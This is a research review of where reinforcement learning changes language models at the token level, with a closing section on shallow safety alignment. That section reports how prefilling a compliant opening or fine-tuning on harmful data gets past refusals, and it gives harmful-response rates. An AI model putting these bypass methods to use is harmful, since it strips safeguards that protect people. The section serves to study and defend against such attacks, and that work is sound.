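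1. It takes the model's next-token distribution, removes every token with less than 2% of the favourite's probability, and rescales the rest. This filters out words that make no sense in context.
2. It looks for written tokens that are among the least likely 1% in the batch and have survived the filter.
3. If such a token is in a wrong response, a KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from the filtered distribution.

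All other tokens train much as in GRPO. With one update per batch, Qwen3-14B trained with Lp-Reg averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points higher than with the entropy mask. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 52.54%, 1.81 points higher than with the mask. But with eight updates per batch, the 32B model did slightly worse with Lp-Reg (50.60%) than with the mask (51.49%).

To compare the two criteria, the researchers applied the same protection to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy. This brought no improvement, and the model's entropy collapsed after a brief rise. Low probability is evidently the better guide to which tokens need protection. But since Lp-Reg still trains on all the other tokens, its success doesn't show that the model learns most from the unlikely ones.

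*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains why unlikely tokens matter for exploration. Rewarding a token that was already likely lowers the entropy at its position, while rewarding a sufficiently unlikely one raises it. A negative advantage reverses both effects. Most tokens in a right response are likely because the model wrote it, so ordinary training tends to reduce entropy. When entropy falls too low, STARE gives more weight to the most surprising tokens in right responses, and it can also reduce the penalty on such tokens in wrong responses. The paper reports gains of 4 to 8 points over DAPO on the AIME. But *CreditFilter* reports that STARE, run with its published settings on Qwen3-8B, scored below DAPO on all three of CreditFilter's benchmarks.

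A different concern is that unlikely tokens have too much influence, since their gradients are so large. Yang and colleagues (2025) developed a method to restrain them. *Which Tokens Matter?* tries to reconcile this with the emphasis on high entropy by using a measure called relative surprisal:

RSI = 1 + ln p(token) / H

A token as surprising as the average draw at its position has an RSI of 0, and a very predictable one has an RSI close to 1. The method trains only on tokens with an RSI between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95. It therefore keeps either word in a 50:50 choice, which has an RSI of 0, and excludes the "wait" with a probability of 2%, which has an RSI of about −39.

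On a set of AIME and AMC problems, this selection raised the average score of Qwen2.5-3B from 18.53% with GRPO to 21.83%. The entropy mask scored 17.86%, and the method of Yang and colleagues scored 18.32%. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained about two points over GRPO. These gains depend on the upper limit, which the researchers set separately for each model size. With the limit at 0.9 for all three, the 3B model gained 3.30 points, but the other two gained only 0.54 and 0.08.

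Compared with the high-entropy tokens, the same tokens also covered more of the positions where the JS divergence between the base and trained models was high. A method that keeps more tokens tends to cover more of these positions, so the comparison is only informative when both methods keep the same number.

Selection by relative surprisal discards "wait" and Lp-Reg protects it, but in a wrong response both weaken the push that would make the word even rarer. In a right response, GRPO with Lp-Reg rewards the word, while selection by relative surprisal ignores it. Neither set of experiments shows which treatment is better there.

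### Taking the advantage into account

Entropy also doesn't reflect the size of the advantage, which is much larger for a group's only correct rollout than for one of many correct rollouts. A moderately uncertain token in the only correct rollout can therefore have a larger gradient than a very uncertain token in one of many correct rollouts.

Lv and colleagues therefore rank tokens by an estimate of gradient magnitude, which is roughly entropy multiplied by the absolute advantage, and train on the top 20%. If there is no KL penalty, a token that clipping has excluded from the update scores zero. In four comparisons on mathematics, using two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math and both DAPO and GRPO, this method scored 1.30 to 3.41 points higher than selecting tokens by entropy alone, but only 0.39 to 2.08 points higher than training on all tokens. Its gains over training on all tokens were similar for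 programming and commonsense questions, from 0.30 to 2.06 points.

These results all come from single runs, so the smaller differences mean little. A larger gain reported for Qwen3-8B is hard to interpret because the competing methods' scores come from the original masking paper, which allowed responses five times as long during training.

### Ranking tokens within each response

The original mask ranks all the tokens in a batch together, which can cause a problem when right and wrong responses differ in uncertainty. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) found that they usually do. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six algorithms and compared right and wrong responses to the same questions. Average token entropy was higher in the wrong responses for all twelve trained models, and clearly higher for ten. A cut across the whole batch will therefore tend to keep a larger share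 of the tokens in wrong responses than in right ones.

Yu and colleagues use this reward-conditioned entropy to diagnose training, not to select tokens. They also show that the overall level of entropy is a poor guide to performance. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero, yet its 7B model scored 71.0% on MATH-500, close to GRPO's 71.8%. The GTPO model did lose some variety, solving 89.6% of the problems when given 64 attempts at each, compared with 93.0% for GRPO and 94.8% for the base model.

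*CreditFilter* avoids the imbalance by ranking tokens only against others in the same response. The most uncertain token has a weight of about 1, and the weight halves with every 10% further down the ranking in right responses and every 14% in wrong ones. *CreditFilter* sets these rates to match the decline in C measured in the base model. It also keeps a minimum weight of 0.1 in right responses and reduces how much right responses to easy questions change the model.

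Over three runs with Qwen3-8B, it averaged 86.0% on MATH-500 and 32.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 78.3% and 22.1% for DAPO. Because its responses were longer, it trained on about twice as many tokens in the same number of steps, but it also led when the researchers compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens. They then varied the ranking, with one run for each version:

| How the tokens were weighted | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
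|---|---|---|---|
| all equally (DAPO) | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| by entropy within each response (CreditFilter) | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| by entropy across the batch | 82.6 | 26.4 | 19.4 |
| in random order within each response | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| by entropy within each response, reversed | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |

Most of this literature lacks the random-order control. Random order did a little better than DAPO but clearly worse than ranking by entropy, which suggests that emphasizing uncertain tokens helps when tokens are compared within a response. In a separate test, the researchers kept the 80/20 mask but applied its cutoff within each response instead of across the batch, and scores rose by 8 to 13 points.

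These effects are large, but DAPO's own results varied widely across three runs, with standard deviations of 10.7 points on MATH-500 and 5.0 points on AIME 2024. Single runs therefore can't establish how much each change contributed.

### Attention entropy

When a transformer computes the next token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information the model takes from it. Attention entropy measures how evenly these weights are spread. It is low when the model draws on a few earlier tokens and high when it draws on many. Li and colleagues found that attention entropy correlates only weakly with token entropy (−0.19), so the two measure different things.

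Training Qwen3-8B on the 20% of tokens with the lowest attention entropy was stable, but the average score was only 31.72%, compared with 34.39% for DAPO on all tokens. When training used the 20% with the highest attention entropy, five of eight runs collapsed. The other three averaged 35.80% and did unusually well on the AIME, at 12.31% against 5.83%, but leaving out the collapsed runs makes this comparison unfair.

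Li and colleagues then kept all tokens and changed their weights during training, first favouring tokens with low attention entropy and later those with high attention entropy. This raised the average to between 37.15% and 37.40%, depending on which layer of the model supplied the attention weights. Repeated runs typically varied by less than a point, so the improvement is probably real. It came from using attention entropy, which token entropy mostly does not capture.

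### Do the alternatives refute the high-entropy account?

The table collects one or two comparisons for each method. Scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks, and only those within a row are comparable.

| Criterion | Base model | All tokens (%) | Top 20% by entropy (%) | This criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability (Lp-Reg) | Qwen3-14B | 57.43 | 57.51 | 60.17 |
| Low probability (Lp-Reg) | Qwen2.5-32B | 48.56 | 50.73 | 52.54 |
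| Relative surprisal | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53 | 17.86 | 21.83 |
| Relative surprisal | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05 | 29.88 | 31.24 |
| Gradient magnitude, DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.47 | 48.81 | 50.14 |
| Gradient magnitude, GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.45 | 46.43 | 49.84 |
| Entropy rank within response (CreditFilter) | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 45.5 | 49.7 |
| Attention entropy, changing weights | Qwen3-8B | 34.39 | 34.35 | 37.40 |

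Every new criterion beats the entropy mask here, but the group that proposed each criterion also ran the comparison. STARE did poorly when another group tested it, so these comparisons may tell us little. Several methods also change more than the choice of tokens. For example, Lp-Reg adds a penalty, and CreditFilter gives less weight to right answers on easy questions.

Even taken at face value, the results refine the high-entropy account and don't show that the model learns mainly at confident positions. The methods add the size of the reward signal, the token written, or a fairer comparison between responses, but they all still use entropy. Gradient magnitude contains it as a factor, relative surprisal uses it as a scale, and CreditFilter ranks by it. When CreditFilter's ranking was reversed, performance fell well below DAPO's.

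Lp-Reg and attention entropy are harder to fit into that account because both improved results by using information that token entropy doesn't contain. They are evidence against the stronger claim that the tokens that matter are simply the 20% with the highest entropy. That claim doesn't follow from the mathematics either, since a position can be highly uncertain and have no effect on the reward.

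The best way to settle the question would be to measure the forking value of many tokens by resampling and see which criterion predicts it best. *CreditFilter* provides some estimates, but only for ranking by entropy, in a model that had not yet begun reinforcement learning.

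## Does the pattern hold for new tasks and longer training?

The measurements of sparse change cover a narrow range of models and tasks. *Sparse but Critical*, the most detailed of them, used models with at most 32 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, science questions and their own training data. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a frontier-scale run. Making it would require the next-token distributions from before and after reinforcement learning, which the companies with the strongest closed models don't release. Evidence about harder tasks and longer runs is therefore mostly indirect.

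Much of it comes from a dispute over whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes the model more likely to write solutions it could already produce. If training only selects among existing solutions, changing a few choices per response could be enough, but teaching a new ability might require changing more.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, then

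pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@64 of 73% and a pass@256 of 99%.

The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. At k = 1, the trained model leads with an average of 45% against 16%. At k = 256, the base model leads with 99.7% against 50%.

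To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n responses, count the correct ones, c, and calculate what share of all possible sets of k responses contains at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct responses out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. The table tracks one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B.

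| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the new problems, pass@1 almost tripled, but the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems at k = 256. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A model trained with SimpleRL solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

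Lucky guesses could inflate these counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for five of the six hardest AIME problems they could judge. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to guess, and the programming results followed the same pattern.

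The team also compared perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the average token in a text. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more predictable responses. This is weaker support for selection than it seems, because if training leaves 98% of next-token distributions almost unchanged, an average over all tokens will barely reflect changes in the other 2%. The test also used only two problems.

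By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses scored clearly higher than its base model at every k. In the earlier comparison, imitation also changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did. The two findings come from different models, but they fit the idea that new abilities come with changes at more positions.

### Longer training and more attempts

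A run of 450 steps may be too short to produce anything new. ProRL, a project at NVIDIA, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. Its successor, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), continued training from the point where ProRL's progress had stopped, after about 3,000 steps. More training of the same kind lowered the mathematics scores, but they began to rise again when the team raised the number of rollouts per question from 16 to 512.

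A larger group is more likely to include a rare solution. If the model finds a solution 1% of the time, 16 rollouts have a 15% chance of including it and 512 have a 99% chance. Liu and colleagues add a less obvious reason, which follows from the softmax. When the rewards in a group are positive on balance, the update pushes down every token that the model didn't sample, including correct ones. The expected size of this effect for a token with probability p and N samples is proportional to

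p² (1 − p)^N

For a token with 1% probability, the second factor falls from 0.85 with 16 samples to 0.006 with 512. This may help explain why pass@k declines at large k in ordinary runs, since training discards correct solutions that no rollout contained. Yue and colleagues also found that increasing the number of rollouts from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

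So a plateau can come from the training recipe. Whether longer runs teach anything new is less clear, because average scores can rise through selection alone. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports both selection and gains after a plateau on school arithmetic. In one experiment, training turned 29 problems from wrong to right, but the base model could already solve all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, and solved them 23.5% of the time on average. In another, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, under lenient marking that didn't depend on the required format.

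### What training does to chess moves

A chess engine can evaluate every move, whereas mathematical text rarely shows which step was right. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. A response earned a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. The team compared the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning.

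On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already the most likely, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Uniform sharpening of the old probabilities, like lowering the temperature, described the changes only moderately well.

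These results are often relevant to the claim that reinforcement learning discovers new solutions, but a move that is "nearly absent" can still turn up over repeated attempts. A move with a probability of 4% would appear in almost half of all groups of 16 attempts. Accordingly, pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models, and sometimes fell slightly, while pass@1 kept rising. Training also made the models consider more alternatives but not look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

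How well a model played after a given amount of reinforcement learning depended heavily on how well it had already learned to predict human games. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly finds, with synthetic tasks, that later training produces real gains in reasoning only if pretraining has taught the model the basic operations.

The chess comparison shows large changes in the final move. These could come from a few altered tokens earlier in the reasoning or from many, so the comparison doesn't measure sparsity in the sense used so far.

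### How much must a model change to solve a harder problem?

Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability p, and training makes it succeed every time. The smallest change that achieves this keeps the correct responses in their original proportions and removes the rest. Each correct response becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence between the trained and base models, over whole responses, is

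D(trained ‖ base) = ln(1/p)

This total is also the sum of the average divergences at each token. Making one side of a 50:50 choice certain adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so dividing the total by 0.693 gives the equivalent number of such choices.

| Base model's success rate | Smallest divergence (nats) | Equivalent number of 50:50 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 20 |

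Even a very hard problem therefore doesn't require dense change. Twenty well-placed choices could be enough in a response of thousands of tokens.

Real training isn't guaranteed to find this minimum, however. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost never receive a reward from 16 rollouts. It has to learn from easier problems first, and may pick up habits unrelated to the hard problem. Without a KL penalty, the reward doesn't discourage these habits as long as the answers are right.

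### Drifting language

One such habit is strange wording. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the average KL divergence from the distribution of human language to the model's distribution, over both reasoning and answers. They prove three results:

- Under RLVR, drift has no upper limit. The reward depends only on the answer, so the reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language while the expected reward stays the same or rises.
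- Under SFT, drift has a finite limit, because the model has to keep predicting a fixed set of texts.
- Any limit on drift also limits the reward that the model can reach.

Drift counts changes in answers as well as in reasoning, so the last result does not imply that the best reasoner must be unreadable. Suppose people get a problem wrong 10% of the time and a model gets it wrong once in a million attempts. Even if the model reasons in ordinary English, the answers alone add about 1.1 nats of drift. If its error rate falls to one in a trillion, drift rises to 2.4 nats, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the extra drift can lie entirely in the answers, but argue that if correct answers followed reasoning that people would read as wrong, the words would still have changed their meaning. This argument does not cover a model that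 reasons better in plain language.

The theorems describe what training permits, so the researchers ran experiments to see what it does in practice. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with both DAPO and SFT, using five random seeds for each combination of model and method. Three other models were then given part of each chain of reasoning, without the question, and predicted which answer it would reach. A negative difference in the table means the reasoning was harder to follow after DAPO than after SFT.

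| Base model | Base accuracy, counting first or last answer (%) | Accuracy after DAPO (%) | Difference in legibility | Difference at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 23 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3 | 12 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 79 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems. Its base model often gave the right answer but then kept inventing new questions until it ran out of space. About two-thirds of its measured gain came from learning to stop, a very sparse change that affects one token at one point in the response. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow. In one example, a Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Llama and Gemma models trained with DAPO from different seeds were also worse at following one another than their SFT counterparts were,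 so the runs seem to have changed the models in different ways.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. With three models and one dataset, they can't easily separate the novelty of the task from other differences between the models. They compare against SFT on clear, human-written solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how far each model moved from its own base.

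If the conclusion is right, though, training on unfamiliar tasks should change the model's predictions at a larger share of positions. A model that chooses a different method needs to differ from its base model only where the methods diverge, but one that develops its own shorthand differs wherever the shorthand appears. The base model may also predict poorly after unfamiliar shorthand, so differences could spread to positions where it would have been confident in ordinary prose. The experiments did not test this prediction, because they measured legibility rather than next-token distributions.

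### When training collapses

Accuracy can also fall during long runs. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with five recipes, including GRPO, DAPO and versions with a divergence penalty. In all five, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly.

Their explanation groups responses into strategies according to how training affects them. Let Uᵢ be the direction in which the weights must move to make response *i* more likely. If response *j* is correct and training reinforces it, the log probability of response *i* changes in proportion to

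Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ

A positive value means the two responses rise together. A strategy is a set of responses that reinforce one another and react similarly to updates from other responses. In a test on mathematics problems, these sets largely matched recognisable solution methods.

Huang, Xu and Li prove that, under certain conditions on learning rate and response length, training concentrates almost all the probability for a problem on a single strategy. They also prove that useful accuracy across a test set requires a minimum number of available strategies. Training eventually leaves fewer than this minimum, and accuracy collapses. A fixed KL penalty can't prevent this if one strategy earns sufficiently more reward than the others. The harm must come from losing strategies that other problems need, since one good strategy is enough to solve a given problem.

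As a remedy, the researchers use another model to generate several methods for each training question, and add a term that keeps any one method from dominating. This beat the strongest alternatives by up to 13.4 points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi. They also propose a warning signal based on how closely the gradients of different responses align. In a GRPO run, the signal crossed its threshold early in training, well before accuracy fell, so it warns of a collapse but gives little indication of when it will happen.

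Nobody seems to have compared next-token distributions before and after such a collapse. Settling on one method might change only a few choices, while a sudden loss of accuracy suggests wider damage. Late training may also disturb the pattern of uncertainty. In the DAPO run described earlier, the set of most uncertain positions was stable for hundreds of steps and then shifted near the end. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a visual reasoning model whose average entropy fell between steps 140 and 220, while extremely uncertain tokens became more common.

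### Code, tools and agents

Studies of code and agents mostly measure where a model is uncertain and rarely measure where training changed it. In Verilog code, *EARL* finds high entropy at tokens that control timing and branching, and low entropy in fixed syntax.

An agent alternates between writing text and reading the results of tools it calls, such as a search engine. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that token entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each result. Entropy rises more after search results than after Python output, perhaps because search results contain more varied text. Their method, ARPO, generates extra continuations at these points when the rise is large enough.

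Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *APPO*, found instead that the most uncertain positions are spread throughout the agent's reasoning. The two findings are compatible. If, for example, 5% of tokens come soon after a tool result and are three times as likely as other tokens to be highly uncertain, they would still make up only 14% of the highly uncertain tokens. Wang, Ma and colleagues also generated new continuations from many positions and found that higher entropy did not reliably mean a less predictable outcome. Their method combines entropy with a measure of how training is changing the probability of the text that follows. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 57.4% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.3% for ARPO.

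Other methods choose different places for an agent to explore. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards uncertainty only at the most uncertain tokens after tool results. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) discourages repeated branching at consecutive uncertain tool calls. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) branches at the tool call itself, because branching after the result can't correct a search for the wrong thing.

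Tokens that state an action may matter more than you would expect from their number. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied small models playing games and shopping online, where these tokens made up 3% to 15% of the output. In a box-pushing game, a score for the model's uncertainty at action tokens had a correlation of 0.54 with how much the reward varied between attempts. For reasoning tokens, the correlation was about zero. They then gave reasoning tokens less weight in training and uncertain actions more weight. With PPO, this raised success rates in every environment, including from 26.2% to 37.5% in the box-pushing game.

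However, the score is a questionable measure of uncertainty. It is −log Σ exp(z), summed over the logits z, so adding the same number to every logit changes the score but not the probabilities. The tasks are also simple, and reasoning might matter more where the right action is harder to find.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after measurement for agents. The trained agents stayed ahead of the base model as k increased, on four benchmarks that included programming and database queries. Yue and colleagues got a different result for single responses, but they had suggested that interaction with an environment might help.

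Yet training mainly improved the agents' recovery from errors, not their choice of actions in general. From the same intermediate states, the trained Qwen3-4B chose better than its base in only 46.8% of cases in programming and 42.8% in a grid game. After a deliberately inserted mistake, it chose better in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases. Much of the trained agents' advantage disappeared when they had few turns to recover in.

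On a set of command-line tasks, Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write what the trained agent wrote. Individual actions remained plausible. Under the base model, they were on average about a seventh as likely as its own actions. But for whole trajectories, the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228 for the trained agent's successes, compared with 26 for the base agent's.

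With natural logarithms, 228 is far more than the 13.8 nats needed to turn a one-in-a-million success into a certainty, so this agent's behaviour changed far more than the minimum that selection requires. The change could still have been either sparse or dense, because 228 nats could come from making about 330 50/50 choices certain or from a difference of 0.02 nats at each of 11,400 tokens.

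## Where in a response does safety training act?

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that this training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, a pattern the paper calls shallow safety alignment.

Safety training typically combines SFT on refusals with preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). In RLHF, the reward reflects which responses people prefer. DPO trains on pairs of responses, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

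### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions, which refuse most harmful requests. Across 330 such requests, Llama's chat version began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then started the base models' responses with a refusal and let the models continue.

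| Opening | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base (%) | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The base models could already continue a refusal, much as the Olmo base model could solve most MATH-500 problems once its response began with a blank line and "Okay".

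To see where training had changed the models, the team took harmful answers to the same 330 requests and computed the KL divergence between the chat and base versions' next-token predictions at each position. The average divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once the chat model has begun to comply, its predictions are close to the base model's, so it tends to continue.

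This measurement doesn't show how far the two versions differ in the later part of a refusal, because the chat models would rarely have written these answers. Averaging by position can also hide a few large changes that fall at different places in different answers. The chat versions differ from their base models in more than safety, so some of the early divergence may come from general chat style.

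### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues' first remedy was to train the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples that paired a harmful request with a refusal. In half of the cases, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came before the refusal. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original responses, to preserve its other behaviour. The training increased the model's divergence from the base model at later positions in the response. When the beginning of a harmful answer was already in place, the original model gave a harmful response 42% to 57% of the time, depending on the length of that beginning. After the extra training, it did so less than 5% of the time.

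The other remedy protects the opening when someone fine-tunes a chat model for a new purpose, which can weaken its refusals even if the new data are harmless. It multiplies each token's ordinary SFT gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + exp(β Δ log p))

Here Δ log p is the change in the token's log probability since fine-tuning began. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, Δ log p is 2.30, and the weight is 0.02 for the third token of a response and 0.89 for the thirtieth. At that point, fine-tuning has almost stopped changing the third token's probability but is still changing the thirtieth's.

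Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 88.9%, but only to 4.6% when a constraint held the first five tokens of the response nearly fixed. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised the rate to 23.4% without the constraint and 3.2% with it, and the summaries were almost as good with the constraint. Constraining the first five tokens was therefore enough to preserve most refusals of ordinary harmful requests, though it lowered Llama's accuracy on school arithmetic by about four points. These tests began with an empty reply, so they don't show whether the model could still refuse after starting to comply.

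### Why the start changes most

One explanation is the training data. People who write example responses don't naturally begin to comply and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces compliant openings that it could learn to recover from. Qi, Qiu and colleagues add in *Shallow Preference Signals* that in preference data, the signal distinguishing the better response is often in its early tokens.

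Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, look to the training process instead. On harmful requests, they found that the divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. They propose two causes:

- **Gradient concentration:** early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive gradients from many terms of the loss.
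- **Signal decay:** later tokens depend on longer contexts, which weakens their gradients.

Signal decay is doubtful as stated, because attention connects each position directly to all earlier ones. Both causes should also apply to mathematical training, which changes many positions far into a response, so they can't easily explain why the decline is so steep for safety training.

The same team treats "base-favored tokens", which the base model considers more likely than the aligned model does, as signs of incomplete learning. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. But any two different distributions must include such tokens, since the probabilities in each sum to 1, so their presence doesn't show that training was incomplete. Still, penalising them during generation cut harmful responses after a compliant start from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most general benchmarks.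 The penalty pushes the model further in the direction that training had taken it, like the Δ log p experiment on mathematics described earlier.

### The autoregressive-consistency theorem

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive the pattern from how predictable a response becomes once it is under way. They call a base model autoregressively consistent if, after some position in each training response, it gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε, however small ε is. Their theorem covers SFT and DPO, and also assumes that:

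- the logits and probabilities respond to the weights at a limited rate;
- the gradient of the loss has a limited size;
- the learning rate is small, and smaller still if training takes more steps.

The proof has four steps:

1. Where one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits barely affect the probabilities. If a matrix lists the effect of every logit on every probability, the sum of its squared entries is below 2ε.
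2. If C limits how strongly the weights affect the logits, the sensitivity of the late probabilities to the weights is below C√(2ε).
3. Late tokens therefore contribute little to the first update, and the update changes their probabilities little.
4. They remain almost as predictable as before, so the argument applies to the next update, and so on to the end of training.

This is the softmax effect that makes confident positions slow to change in RLVR, applied to the later part of a refusal. However, the theorem's assumptions are demanding. Its condition on the learning rate limits the total distance the weights can move, however many steps training takes. It also requires text to be much more predictable than real text is. When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. The limit √(2ε)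 is a useful 0.14 when ε is 0.01, but it rises to 1 when ε is 0.5, which is higher than the softmax could ever reach. The average may combine many near-certain tokens with some very uncertain ones, so the argument could still hold at many positions. The researchers present the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption.

Lyu and colleagues found that a model also often continues harmful text that appears partway through a refusal, so protecting only the opening is not enough. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to recover from a bad start, 4% to 21% of its responses were still harmful after such a start, and 18% to 34% were harmful when the harmful text came later. Training it to recover at the most vulnerable of 32 positions in each refusal reduced the rate for later harmful text to between 3% and 6%.

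### Where the harm is settled

For reinforcement learning, Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives an explanation that doesn't need later tokens to be predictable. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first t tokens. The contribution of position t to the gradient of expected harm is

E[ Cov(hₜ, ∇ log p(tokenₜ)) ]

where the covariance is over the tokens the model might write there. If they all lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. Young calls the point after which nothing affects the harm the harm horizon, and proves that later positions contribute nothing to the gradient.

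Young measures how much a position matters by the variance in hₜ that comes from the choice of token there. This is the forking value described earlier, with harm in place of success. Forking value depends on how uncertain a token is and how much it affects the outcome. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that later tokens have low uncertainty, and Young's is that they don't affect harm.

Young notes that late predictions can still shift through the spillover between positions described earlier, but the theory predicts that this shift won't make the model better at recovering. A large late divergence would therefore not prove that the model can recover.

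The harm horizon also depends on what the model does. If a model sometimes stops midway through a harmful reply, its choice at that point affects the harm, so reinforcement learning can reward stopping. Young proposes a penalty at every position for failing to turn back, which would give a training signal even where the model almost never turns back.

### Safety tokens

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked which words safety training favours. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions and calculated how much more probability it gave each word in the vocabulary than its base model did, averaged over all positions. They called the top 50 "safety tokens". The first ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

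Adding 5 to the logits of these 50 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing so for random tokens had almost no effect. But adding 5 multiplies a token's odds by 148 at every step, and the test didn't measure whether the model could still answer harmless questions. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the rate of harmful responses only to 41.5%, so most of the model's safe responses didn't depend on them.

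The team's method, PACT, keeps the probabilities of these tokens close to the original model's during later fine-tuning and leaves the other tokens' probabilities mostly free to change. With PACT, between 5.75% and 9.27% of responses were harmful on one benchmark and between 13.5% and 29.5% on another, while task accuracy was similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning. *SafeSteer* (2026) similarly limits its training loss to a small set of safety tokens.

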